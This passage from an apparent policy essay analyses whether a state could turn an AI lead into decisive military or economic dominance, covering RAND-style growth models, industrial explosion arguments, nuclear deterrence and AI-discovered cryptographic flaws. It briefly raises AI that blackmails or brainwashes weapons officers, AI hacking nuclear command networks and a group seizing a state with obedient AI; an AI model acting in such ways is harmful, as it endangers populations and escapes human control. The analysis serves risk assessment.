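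A country that defected in secret would also reveal its system by using it widely, so its rival would begin to catch up just as the benefits began to grow. If the defector hid the system to keep its rival from responding, it would lose most of the benefits. It can avoid this dilemma only if adoption is very fast or if it doesn't need wide adoption.

### AI that does the whole job

Earlier technologies usually took over part of a job, so employers had to reorganize the rest. An AI system that could do everything a remote employee does might not require this, because the company could give it the employee's accounts and files and have it report to the same manager.

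If a machine could do the same work as a person for a small fraction of the wage, the saving would be large even if nobody redesigned anything, because wages make up more than half of national income in most rich countries. The first electric factories seem to have gained little from simply replacing steam engines with electric motors, but that change saved only some of the cost of power.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that much of what an organisation knows is not written down, so AI would have to learn it on the job, often separately in each organisation. They add that privacy rules would limit what copies of the AI could share. This is a reason to expect some delay, but not by itself a delay of decades, since new human employees face the same problem and usually become useful within months.

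Their second answer is that jobs are harder to automate than they look. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Forecasters now expect radiology to grow for decades. Narayanan notes that this doesn't seem to be because radiologists are better than AI at any particular task, and suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks. The example shows that AI experts can misjudge a profession badly, but if the remaining obstacles to replacing radiologists are liability, habit and regulation, a determined government could override some of them.

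The guide also describes how OpenAI sent its own engineers in 2025 to help customers such as the tractor maker John Deere use its models. Even the company with the most to gain from easy adoption found that customers needed help, though an AI system that could do a whole job might install itself.

A third answer is that as machines take over tasks, the economy depends increasingly on whatever remains slow. Once machines can do a task, its cost and value tend to fall, and people move to tasks that machines cannot yet do. If AI did all desk work tomorrow, output would still need mines, power stations, factories and people to build them. The reply that AI could do whole jobs is therefore strongest for work done on a computer. A state that wanted more ships or missiles would have to wait for robots or its existing workers to build them.

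Segal is less sure that followers would benefit from the delay. He warns that if AI can improve itself rapidly and still needs enormous amounts of energy, computing power and money, the gap between leading countries and the rest could widen until countries without these resources could never catch up. His warning concerns middle powers such as India and Japan, many of which hope that using AI well will matter as much as inventing it. China, the rival an American defector would worry about most, has far more resources than they do, so the warning applies less to it.

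### Uses that need no wide adoption

A state that wants to overpower a rival doesn't need to adopt AI widely. In their later essay, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI, which is a slow process.

In this case slow adoption hurts the country under attack, because it has to repair software in thousands of organisations. Kapoor and Narayanan list schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies among those with weak defences. They think defenders have an advantage in the long run because defenders can use the same tools and have better access to their own systems. But they recall that when the internet was young, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines before defences improved. A defector with the best model might get a similar period in which to attack, and would know in advance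 when it began.

Armed forces as a whole seem to be early in adopting AI. Paul Scharre, who studies military technology, told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that AI makes up roughly 1 per cent of the US defence budget. He sees the rivalry with China as a competition over whose military can adopt AI successfully. Scharre expects militaries to adopt it fastest in cyberwarfare, because logistics slow physical warfare while cyber operations already move at machine speed.

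AI's share of a military budget is a weak measure of how much the military uses it, because software costs little compared with ships and aircraft, and private investors have paid for most of the development of commercial models. Segal reports that the American armed forces were using Anthropic's Claude to support operations in Iran even as the Pentagon was declaring the company a risk to its supply chain. Armed forces can therefore put a commercial model to use in a war quickly, even during a serious dispute with its supplier. This does not show that Claude changed the outcome of any operation.

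Weapons research needs only a small number of AI users at first. A few hundred scientists with much better AI might design a new sensor or missile years before their rivals could. But their country would still have to test the design, build it in useful numbers and train people to operate it. AI can speed up calculations more easily than field trials.

How much this matters depends on how many weapons a country needs. The United States used two atomic bombs against Japan in 1945 without first spreading nuclear technology through its economy. But making them took several years, enormous factories and more than 100,000 workers, which would be hard to hide from inspectors today. Japan also had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate.

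## Could a lead in AI grow into permanent economic dominance?

A country that couldn't turn its lead in AI into a quick victory might still grow so rich that its rival could never compete with it again. The lead would have to keep widening while both countries put AI to use. Sytsma's RAND model, published in February 2026, describes what would make a lead widen or fade.

### Three gaps and the links between them

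The model compares a leader with a follower in technology (how good their AI is), deployment (how much of the economy's work it does) and hardware (the chips, data centres and energy that run it). The gap in each is the natural logarithm of the leader's level divided by the follower's. A gap of 0 means the two are level, 0.7 means the leader has about twice as much as the follower, and 4.6 means it has about a hundred times as much.

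Call these gaps T, D and H, and the gap in income Y. Once the leader's initial advantages have worn off, the yearly changes are

change in T = βD − aT

change in D = ρT − bD

change in H = μY − cH.

The follower copies technology, adopts AI and builds data centres, so the gaps in technology, deployment and hardware would shrink at rates a, b and c if nothing renewed them. But wider use of AI produces data and experience that improve it (with strength β), better AI is worth using more widely (ρ), and a richer country can buy more hardware (μ). If investment responds quickly, the economic gap Y equals the technology gap T plus the deployment gap D, all measured in logs, so twofold leads in technology and deployment make the leader four times as rich.

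A lead in technology can therefore renew itself through deployment. In an example that Sytsma calls the development flywheel, β and ρ are both 0.9, and a and b are both 0.2. A technology gap of 1 adds 0.9 a year to the deployment gap, which also loses a fifth of its size each year, so the deployment gap heads towards 4.5. A deployment gap of 4.5 then pushes the technology gap towards 20. One trip round the loop has multiplied the lead by 20. In general, the lead grows if

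βρ > ab,

which in this example is 0.81 against 0.04. AI never has to improve itself for this to work.

A leader in this position would soon want to run more AI than its hardware could handle. Deployment then slows down, and only the AI that is actually running produces experience. The lead can still grow, but it has to do so through investment. The leader spends its extra income on hardware, runs more AI, learns from it and earns more. This loop widens the gap if

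βμ > a(c − μ).

In the flywheel example, μ is 0.1 and c is 0.2, which gives 0.09 compared with 0.02. A twofold income lead would grow to a hundredfold one in a little under three years with unlimited hardware, and in about 12 years with scarce hardware.

Applying both tests to Sytsma's examples shows how much can depend on hardware.

| Example | Plentiful hardware: βρ and ab | Scarce hardware: βμ and a(c − μ) |
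|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | 0.005 and 0.0625: gap closes | 0.0005 and 0.06: gap closes |
| Stable gap | 0.08 and 0.0225: gap widens | 0.01 and 0.015: gap closes |
| Development flywheel | 0.81 and 0.04: gap widens | 0.09 and 0.02: gap widens |

In the "stable gap" example, only a shortage of chips stops the leader from pulling further ahead. Even then, the gap takes about 32 years to halve, so the follower could eventually catch up but would remain behind for a generation.

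Sytsma models an intelligence explosion by changing the sign of the first decay rate, so that a lead in technology grows faster than rivals can copy it. The gap then grows for any values of the other links within the ranges Sytsma considers.

### Four thousand simulations

Nobody knows the real values, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges and ran the model 4,000 times. The leader's head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and investment responded quickly in half of the runs and slowly in the rest.

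The leader reached a hundredfold income gap within 20 years in 39 per cent of runs with a three-month head start and slow investment, and in 62 per cent with a two-year head start and fast investment. Across all settings the share was just over half. The two sides converged in 20 to 24 per cent of runs, depending on these settings. To open a hundredfold gap in 20 years from an equal start, an economy would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than its rival. If it then spent a tenth of its income on hardware, its annual hardware spending would be ten times the follower's entire annual output.

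The other runs also met Sytsma's definition of a decisive economic advantage, because the gap was set to keep growing. But after 20 years the leader in these runs was only about 30 per cent richer on average. A lead can reinforce itself for two decades and still give a government very little power over its rival.

An intelligence explosion occurred in 96 per cent of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap. These runs took about ten years on average, though Sytsma notes that some took only three. The 82 runs that reached the gap without an explosion took a median of 14.5 years. Of these, 80 got there through investment in hardware and two through the flywheel alone.

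Sytsma also tested what the follower could do once the leader was five times as rich. The most effective policy, "full-stack denial", restricts the leader's computing power, slows its research and makes it harder for the leader to turn income into hardware. Its strong form prevented a hundredfold gap in 92.8 per cent of the runs without an explosion but only 11.5 per cent of those with one. This is mainly because strong denial, as modelled, subtracts 0.06 from the rate at which a technology lead widens itself, so a lead that was widening at a rate of 0.3 still widens at 0.24. Acting earlier helps, but even then strong denial worked in only about a quarter of the explosive runs.

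"Prevented" here means that the gap stayed below a hundredfold until year 20. In runs without an explosion, strong denial delayed the hundredfold gap by nearly seven years even when it failed to prevent it. In a typical run, a delay that long would push the gap past the end of the simulation, so some of the gaps counted as prevented may only have been delayed.

Denial also requires the follower to have some control over what the leader needs. The United States could restrict China's chips far more easily than China could restrict America's, though China could hold back refined rare earths and other materials. The model doesn't account for whether the follower has any such control.

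### Why these shares are not probabilities

Half of the runs ended in dominance, but that does not mean dominance has a 50 per cent chance. Sytsma sampled the rate at which a technology gap reinforces itself uniformly between −0.30 and 0.50. Since 62.5 per cent of that range is above zero, about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs assumed an intelligence explosion from the outset.

About 78 per cent of the runs with an explosion reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5 per cent of the runs without an explosion. A reader who accepted Sytsma's other ranges but gave a self-widening technology gap only a one-in-five chance would put the chance of a hundredfold gap at about 20 per cent.

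The upper limit of 0.50 comes from Eth and Davidson's work on software feedback and two assumptions. These are that half of software progress matters for the quality of a country's technology, and that a quarter of the leader's speed-up remains after rivals copy its advances. Nobody has measured how much remains. The calculation also gives how fast a leader with automated research would pull ahead, but the model requires how much that speed rises as the lead grows.

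The model then keeps the rate constant for 20 years, although software improvement would probably reach a limit well before that. At a rate of 0.5, a 10 per cent lead in technology would grow to a hundredfold lead in less than eight years, and by year 20 the ratio would have more than 900 digits. Sytsma acknowledges that if followers caught up faster when they were further behind, fewer runs would diverge, and those that did would level off at a very large but finite gap.

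The other ranges matter too. Sytsma let β and ρ vary from 0 to 1 because no evidence exists for either. Without an explosion, the midpoints of all the ranges give a βρ of 0.25 and an ab of about 0.03, so a typical draw passes the flywheel test easily and only scarce hardware holds the leader back. The hardware test is much closer, at 0.026 against 0.028, which puts the midpoint almost exactly on the line between convergence and dominance. A modest change to the ranges could tip many runs either way.

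Some of the head starts are also very large. With fast investment and mid-range values, a two-year head start would make the leader about seven times as rich as the follower before any feedback or catch-up. No real country has an advantage that large from owning models a few months ahead of its rival's.

Recent experience offers a rough check on the hardware loop. Abiri notes in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that the United States has about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China, and attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024 to China's $9.3 billion, but has not gained a durable lead in capability. This suggests that copying is fast, or that extra hardware improves technology less than Sytsma's higher values imply. Sytsma fairly replies that DeepSeek's success in early 2025 narrowed the gap in capability, but not necessarily those in deployment and infrastructure.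 In the model, however, an infrastructure gap becomes decisive only if it eventually produces better technology.

### Work that AI can't do

Sytsma assumes that AI can replace human labour completely, and that one unit of AI does the work of 1 to 16 people. The upper figure assumes a machine that works around the clock, about four times as many hours as a person, and is also four times as efficient. Output can then grow as fast as a country can add machines, even if its workforce does not grow.

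In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) assume the opposite, that every task is essential and the scarcest ones limit output. They calibrate their model on American data since 1950. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, incomes explode, but only around 2060, when machines take over the last tasks people still do.

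In an appendix, Sytsma relaxes the assumption and concludes that a decisive advantage remains possible, because human labour limits output less as AI does more of the work. This holds only if AI substitutes fairly well for people. Suppose the leader has 100 AI workers for each person and the follower has 10. With perfect substitution, the leader has about nine times as much effective labour. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, which is close to an estimate for capital and labour that Jones and Tonetti cite, Sytsma's more general formula gives the leader only 9 per cent more, and adding more AI workers would barely help.

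The two models may describe different periods. If AI could do every task, including physical work, no scarce human tasks would limit it. Sytsma's 20 years would then begin when such AI arrived and had the robots it needed, possibly well after a laboratory breakthrough.

The follower in Sytsma's model also has no allies and never considers sabotage or war. Sytsma tests only economic responses, which begin once the gap is already large. *Against racing to AGI*, however, predicts that states would consider both sabotage and military attack to avoid subservience to a rival with better AI. A leader therefore might not get the decade it needs, though it could use its growing wealth to protect itself. Sytsma also assumes that both sides keep control of their AI.

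### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Tom Davidson makes the more ambitious argument, in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), that a country that came to produce nearly all of the world's output could dominate the others without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. He presents the argument as speculative and its conclusions as tentative.

When two economies grow at the same steady rate, the ratio between them stays constant. But if AI and robots can do all work, a country can use its output to build more of them, which produce more output, so growth speeds up as the economy gets bigger. A larger economy would then grow faster than a smaller one even with identical technology. Most economists don't expect AI to accelerate growth this much.

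Suppose, as in Davidson's illustration, that one bloc starts with 60 per cent of world output and the rest of the world with 40, and that each one's percentage growth rate is proportional to its size. If world output starts at 100, the rest of the world grows from 40 to only 100 while the leading bloc grows from 60 to 600. When the bloc reaches 6,000, the rest is at about 118, less than 2 per cent of the total. The formula eventually gives infinite output, which is impossible, but the leader would be dominant long before it reached any physical limit.

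The leader needs to start with more than half of world output, because otherwise the other countries could trade with each other and outgrow it. The United States produces about a quarter. Davidson points out that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 per cent. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half, so a bloc could in principle start sooner than a single country.

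Davidson doesn't think a leading country's dependence on trade would protect the countries behind it. No country makes everything it needs, and replacing the Dutch company ASML's chip-making machines, for instance, would be slow and expensive. But if a break in trade cut every country's output to a third of its previous level, a leader with more than half of the world economy would still have more than half, and it might recover quickly if its economy was doubling every year. Davidson also notes that members of a winning bloc might worry that part of the bloc would later dominate the rest, though a shared ideology or a single government could hold them together.

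Copying is a much bigger problem. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn a great deal by helping, say, German manufacturers build robots in Germany, which would then build more robots there. To prevent this, the US government would have to block sales that made its own companies and citizens richer. Davidson thinks a government might do this if it led an alliance against authoritarian rivals, or if a small group had seized power and used obedient AI to run the state. Otherwise the technology would probably spread.

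A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, disagreed, arguing that if AI made progress 100 times faster in one country, people elsewhere would still take months to dissect its products, which would be obsolete by then. Davidson answered that AI would speed up copying too, but conceded that a rival six months behind in an intelligence explosion might have much worse AI to copy with. But once software progress slowed, the rival would have nearly equal AI and could use the remaining years of industrial growth to catch up.

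The disagreement therefore depends largely on how fast factories and robots can multiply. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, uses data on American industry to estimate that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. If the United States grew at that rate while the rest of the world did not grow at all, its share of world output would rise from 25 to about 32 per cent in six months and pass half after about 19 months. If its output doubled every three months instead, its share would reach 57 per cent in six months. Davidson thinks it is hard to know whether doubling times under three months would come that soon, so a lead of a few months is probably too short for a country to outgrow the rest of the world unless physical production grows far faster than Binder estimates.

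The winner of the race to AGI might not win the industrial race that follows. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher William MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian states might have an advantage in building factories and robots quickly. China has a large manufacturing base, so it could win the industrial race even if it loses the race to AGI.

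A country might make a temporary lead permanent by claiming resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that claimed most of the solar system during a few years of superior technology could stay ahead even after its rivals had copied that technology. Davidson leaves open whether a country with 60 per cent of world output could claim much more than 60 per cent of those resources.

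### A prize that takes a decade

In the earlier toy example of how the size of the prize affects restraint, the winner received 10 a year for ever, starting after one year, and the agreement broke once the chance of winning passed 11 per cent. If the winner has to race for the first nine years and collects only from the tenth, the threshold rises to about 29 per cent. With that delay, a prize of 4 a year would no longer break the agreement even if victory were certain.

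These figures use the earlier discount factor of 0.9. At 0.98, a ten-year wait would raise the threshold for the large prize only from about 12 to 15 per cent. A slow prize is therefore a weak temptation for a leader focused on the next election, but a stronger one for a leader who plans generations ahead.

Waiting also gives the rival time to respond. Suppose a defector would have a 60 per cent chance of winning if nobody interfered, but each year there is a one-in-ten chance that sabotage, an embargo or a copied design ends its lead. If winning takes ten years, its chance falls to about 21 per cent. At those odds, an impatient government would keep the agreement, although a patient one might not.

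The same delay could make the rival more nervous. Sytsma finds that weak measures taken early often do more than strong ones taken late, so a government that fears permanent dominance has reason to act before it can be sure that a gap will keep growing. This makes punishment for cheating more likely, which helps deter cheating, but it also makes the government more likely to mistake an ordinary boom for the start of a breakout. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) instead recommends making a country's AI industry more resilient, modeled on the measures that steadied the Cold War nuclear rivalry. A country confident that it could survive a rival's early lead would have less reason to strike at the first sign of one.

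Growth could also tempt countries to defect long before any of them became dominant. In Forethought's *How fast is post AGI growth*, Binder argues that competition makes it hard for countries to hold growth down. If automated economies double every year, a country that starts a year late will have an economy half the size of an otherwise equal rival's, even if neither ever dominates the other. An agreement reached after AI can run factories would have to offer some protection against that loss.

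Under an agreement that stopped new AI models before then, neither side could use what it learns from deployment to train better AI, so β would be zero. Neither the flywheel nor the hardware loop could then widen the gap, and within Sytsma's ranges all three gaps would eventually close. A state that defected openly could restart the loops, but its rival would see this and could restart its own training. A secret defector would have to rely on an intelligence explosion to gain a lasting economic lead, because deploying its AI widely would expose the defection.

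## Could a lead in AI defeat a nuclear-armed rival?

Russia's nuclear weapons protect it from a much richer America, and North Korea is an even clearer example. The United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic output, yet they have had little success in making its government do anything it strongly opposes. The policy researcher Sam Winter-Levy gave this example on the 80,000 Hours podcast while discussing "The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?", his 2025 Foreign Affairs article with the lawyer Nikita Lalwani. A state that broke an AI agreement to dominate a nuclear power would need a way around that power's weapons.

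The political scientist James Fearon doubts that AI will provide a decisive strategic advantage. In "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution", a chapter in the RAND and Perry World House collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that nuclear weapons changed world politics because a country can use them to destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. Size and strength used to count most in wars between great powers. Fearon compares a confrontation between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome, for example because its survival is at stake.

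Aschenbrenner takes the opposite view in *Situational Awareness*, his 2024 essay series. He predicts that a lead of a couple of years in superintelligence would let its holder destroy an adversary's nuclear forces before the adversary could fire them, and without heavy losses. His precedent is the Gulf War of 1991, in which a coalition with technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's beat the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition had 292 dead, and Iraq had 20,000 or more. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the precedent shows only how lopsided a conventional battle can become, which Fearon doesn't dispute.

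### How much retaliation is too much?

To gain a decisive advantage over a rival with a second-strike capability, an attacker has to reduce the harm it expects from retaliation to a level it considers acceptable (Patell and Guest 2026, *Demonstrating Restraint*). The attacker could destroy the rival's weapons on the ground and at sea, stop the order to fire them, intercept them in flight, or combine these methods.

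Suppose the defender has 300 warheads that can reach the attacker. The table shows how many would arrive on average and, in brackets, the chance that none would. The figures are invented and treat the fate of each warhead as independent of the others.

| Share destroyed before launch | No missile defence | Defence stops 80% | Defence stops 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30 (0%) | 6 (0.2%) | 0.6 (55%) |
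| 95% | 15 (0%) | 3 (5%) | 0.3 (74%) |
| 98% | 6 (0.2%) | 1.2 (30%) | 0.1 (89%) |
| 99.9% | 0.3 (74%) | 0.06 (94%) | 0.01 (99%) |

A strike that destroyed 95 per cent of the warheads would be an extraordinary military success. Even if a defence then stopped four in five of the rest, the attacker would still have a 95 per cent chance of losing at least one city. Combining two very good systems works much better than relying on either alone, which helps Aschenbrenner's case, since he expects AI to improve everything at once.

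In practice the warheads' fates would be correlated. Winter-Levy says that one submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, which would survive or sink together, and a trick that worked once against the attacker's sensors would probably work everywhere. For the same average number of surviving warheads, this correlation makes complete success more likely than the table indicates, but failure much worse.

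Strategists disagree about whether an attacker could accept losing a few cities. Most academics think that even this would make victory meaningless, so it hardly matters whether AI raises the share of a rival's weapons destroyed in a first strike from 70 per cent to 90. American policy has long favoured "damage limitation", on the grounds that losing two cities is far better than losing 20. Its supporters add that a country able to limit the damage can threaten more convincingly, even if it never attacks. On their view, well before a lead in AI allowed a country to disarm its rival, it could bring some bargaining power, which would be valuable but fall far short of domination.

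### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Aschenbrenner expects better sensors and analysis to locate even the quietest submarines, as well as the trucks that carry missiles around Russia and China. AI suits this task in some respects. American satellites and listening posts probably collect more data than human analysts can examine, and a program that combined many faint signals could greatly reduce the area to search.

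Submarines are harder to target. The oceans cover well over a hundred million square miles, radar barely penetrates seawater, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have occasionally collided with each other. A sensor network able to track them all would have to be enormous and extend into waters that the rival patrols. Even then, the attacker would need to locate every submarine at the same moment.

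The United States came closer to being able to disarm a nuclear-armed rival than people often assume. From the 1960s to the 1980s, its navy was quite good at following Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow stretches of sea to reach the open ocean. The Soviet Union was slow to respond, but the American advantage never grew large enough for a disarming strike. Winter-Levy cites a recent study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain a reliable deterrent for at least another 20 years.

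Launchers on land are easier to find but also easy to disguise. Their owner can drape netting over roads, build dummies and move the real launchers at night or under cloud. Lalwani and Winter-Levy stress that this takes little technology. A country several years behind in AI could still greatly increase the number of places an attacker had to watch, so it does not need to match the leader's models to keep its weapons safe.

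### Stopping missiles in flight

A country that couldn't find all of its rival's missiles might try to shoot down the rest. Aschenbrenner thinks AI could make interceptors more accurate and robot factories could build thousands of them for every enemy missile. He points to an Iranian attack in which Israel and its allies reportedly stopped 99 per cent of about 300 missiles. The remaining 1 per cent is about three missiles, which could have destroyed three cities if they had carried nuclear warheads.

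Intercontinental missiles are also much harder to stop. They travel at about 20 times the speed of sound and arrive in roughly half an hour. The defender also has to protect a whole continent. Winter-Levy mentions a possible American system that could cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might block North Korea's few missiles, but not an arsenal the size of Russia's.

AI could reduce that cost, but it would also make the attacker's countermeasures cheaper. A decoy usually costs less than the interceptor it wastes. An AI system has to learn to tell decoys from warheads by studying the attacker's tests, which the attacker can stage to mislead it. Fearon adds that perfect missile defence would push rivals towards weapons that bypass it. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a very long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, partly out of concern about American missile defences.

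A missile shield would also be a poor choice for a state cheating on an agreement. The state could not hide thousands of new interceptors and the factories that made them, so its rival would have years to prepare.

### Disrupting command and control

Winter-Levy finds hacking the most plausible route and the hardest to assess. If AI could break into the networks that carry warnings and orders, a rival might keep all its missiles but be unable to fire them in time. Models such as Claude Mythos Preview have shown how quickly AI's hacking skills can improve.

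Nuclear networks are much harder targets than company networks. The American network consists of more than 150 systems, many of which duplicate one another, and some countries have command bunkers 700 metres underground. Operators can isolate the most important computers from outside networks. An intruder would probably need to stay inside undetected for a long time, and could not rehearse on the real system because an attempt that was discovered might look like the start of a war. The intruder could rehearse on a copy, but its accuracy would depend on how much they knew about the real system, which is kept secret.

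Success would also be temporary. Fearon points out that the weapons would still be there when the operators restored communications, so the attacker would have to destroy them in the meantime or overthrow the government. Some countries have also prepared for the loss of their leaders. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which their commanders open if they conclude that an attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to trigger retaliation if its leaders were killed.

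Winter-Levy acknowledges that these precautions carry a risk. If governments let junior officers or machines launch weapons, a disarming strike becomes less attractive, but an accidental war becomes more likely.

### Weapons nobody has invented

Aschenbrenner's more ambitious suggestions include millions or billions of mouse-sized drones that would slip into a country and sabotage its nuclear forces, and some unknown way to disable the weapons remotely. Fearon compares such arguments to Calvinball, a game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* in which players make up the rules as they go. If AI can do anything the laws of physics allow, there is no point in discussing defences. But then racing makes little sense either, because nobody could trust even their own government with such power.

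Fearon instead looks for things that no AI could do. An AI could not predict which way a general would attack if the general decided by tossing a coin in private, or foresee events that depend on vast amounts of information it doesn't have. It would still need time to produce a new weapon and train people to use it, and a hidden project would have no industry to build billions of drones.

Fearon allows an exception for AI that could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders or the officers who control its weapons. He isn't sure what anyone could do about that, but he considers the idea far-fetched and notes that such an AI would create much larger problems than the loss of nuclear deterrence.

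His argument is weakest against surprises, because a country cannot prepare a countermeasure to something it hasn't imagined. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), who work with Los Alamos National Laboratory, give a scientific example of how badly forecasts can fail in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*. Between 1994 and 2016, the accuracy of predicted structures for the most complex proteins rose from about 14 to 32 per cent. At that rate, researchers would have waited until the 2070s for the accuracy that the AI system AlphaFold reached within a few years. They conclude that patching the existing American deterrent may not be enough. They recommend preparing many different ways to retaliate, since one breakthrough is unlikely to defeat them all, but warn that this could set off an arms race.

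### Being able to attack and being sure enough to try

Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system's report that it had located all of China's nuclear weapons. Engineers could test the sensors and missiles separately but not the whole attack, and Fearon argues that there are no past events from which to calculate its chances of success. The rival may also be using AI to deceive. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes the RAND researcher Edward Geist's view that AI could be a "fog of war machine", because it may help the hiding side more than the searching side.

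Invented numbers can illustrate how demanding the decision to strike is. Suppose a successful strike is worth 1 to the attacker, doing nothing is worth 0, and a failed strike is worth −20 because the attacker would lose cities. The strike is then worthwhile only if its chance of success exceeds about 95 per cent. If the AI system puts the chance at 99 per cent, officials still have to be at least 96 per cent sure that the rival hasn't fooled it.

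In a crisis the calculation changes, because waiting is no longer safe. If the president thinks there is an even chance that the rival will strike first, which would also mean a loss of 20, waiting is worth −10. A strike then looks worthwhile even if its chance of success is only 48 per cent. Fearon therefore worries more about two frightened governments in a confrontation than about a planned attack in peacetime. Rendall and colleagues note that even unfounded fears of a first strike could make states quick to fire.

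Doubt about whether a strike would work deters an attack only if the attacker's leaders feel that doubt. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* warns that leaders under stress tend to trust a machine's analysis over their own judgement, although AI systems often sound confident when they are wrong. Leaders who wrongly believe a strike would work could therefore bring disaster on both sides.

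A state that breaks the agreement is therefore gambling both that it can build the capability before its rival catches up and that it will then be confident enough to use it. If it builds the capability but doesn't dare use it, it will have lost the agreement and frightened a nuclear power, though having the capability might still strengthen its position in negotiations.

The main reason to take the danger seriously is that AI might produce military advantages faster than rivals can adapt. Winter-Levy thinks the outcome depends on whether it does. Large nuclear weapons systems take years to change. Construction of the first American Columbia-class submarine began in 2020 and is due to finish in 2031, and Generous and colleagues say that even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade. Decoys, netting and new patrol routes take much less time, but a country will adopt them only if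 it knows it is in danger.

A nuclear-armed rival might not know about another country's lead in AI. Ocean sensors and missile shields are visible, but a program that extracts more from data a country already collects leaves no trace outside that country's computers. This is probably the best military opportunity for a secret defector, since it needs no factories or new equipment. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) also argues that a large lead could weaken the restraint that fear of retaliation has imposed since the late 1950s.

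The prospect of such an opportunity gives the rival a reason to act early. In one version of Patell and Guest's model, a country that fears domination weighs the harm from a preventive conflict against the harm it would suffer if the leader turned aggressive. If domination would be five times as bad as the conflict, the country attacks once it thinks the chance of aggression is above 20 per cent. It may do so even if the leader has no such plans and the technology would never work. In their introduction to the RAND collection, Jim Mitre and the other editors call Fearon's analysis powerful, but add that fear of a disarming strike could lead to war even if the strike is a technical fantasy.

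LawAI, a legal research institute, describes two cases. If nuclear deterrence survives AI, the winner of the race will not rule the world. If it doesn't, the world becomes much more dangerous whoever wins, because threatened countries will take great risks to preserve their ability to retaliate. Deterrence seems more likely to erode partially than to survive intact or fail completely, and partial erosion could create most of the danger while giving the winner little of the advantage.

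### The weaknesses in cryptography

In 2026 AI produced something close to a secret strategic advantage, although the companies that found it were not looking for a weapon. In a code-breaking example the year before, Generous and colleagues estimated that half a dozen mathematicians might need a year and about a million dollars to develop one promising but unlikely idea, while AI agents could generate and test a thousand ideas for a few hundred dollars. This approach could succeed even if nearly all the ideas were useless, as long as someone could easily recognise one that worked.

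At first, companies published what they found. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described improved attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither result affected any system in use.

A later announcement was more guarded. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies, working separately, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They found them while testing unreleased models and reported them to the US government. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and do not affect the American post-quantum cryptography standards, which rest on different mathematics and are meant to withstand quantum computers. The companies see no immediate threat to the public.

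The companies did not name the vulnerable algorithms. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) reports that they have restricted access to the findings and will not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. Outsiders therefore cannot judge how serious the problem is. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, called the discoveries a "significant threat", but in a joint statement the same day, it and two other agencies said they had found no immediate and widespread threat. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that Britain's cyber security agency, which the NSA had briefed, considers the discovery new and valid but not an immediate threat.

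VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, adds that the companies and the government had been talking privately since the summer. Google had also reported progress, but less. The companies had not broken the encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The government asked them to pause the work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China would steal it. It is unclear whether all of the companies paused.

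A few companies and officials kept an important AI discovery secret for months. This supports the fear that a defector could do the same, and a defector would have had no reason to warn anyone. The case still falls well short of a decisive advantage, partly because the attack was unfinished. At least two laboratories also made such discoveries independently within months of each other, so a rival with good models might make them too. The two companies acknowledged this, writing that "American labs are not the only research labs".

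The weaknesses also threatened the country that found them. American banks, companies and agencies presumably rely on the same mathematics as everyone else, so the government could protect them only by telling them to replace their encryption, which also alerted its rivals. The NSA told operators of national security systems to switch to post-quantum encryption immediately, and the two companies brought their own switch forward by several years, to the first half of 2027. A state that wanted to exploit such a flaw could quietly replace its own encryption first, but a sudden, unexplained replacement would be a clue that the flaw existed.

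Even completely breaking a nuclear power's encryption would not disarm it. Intelligence agencies would gain a great deal, including from old messages they had stored but could not read, and the break might help locate some weapons. But Fearon expects nuclear forces to be able to protect their most important messages with random codes printed on paper, and a submarine crew with sealed orders needs no message. The Allies read a large share of Germany's secret military communications during the Second World War and still had to defeat its armies.

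### The American nuclear monopoly

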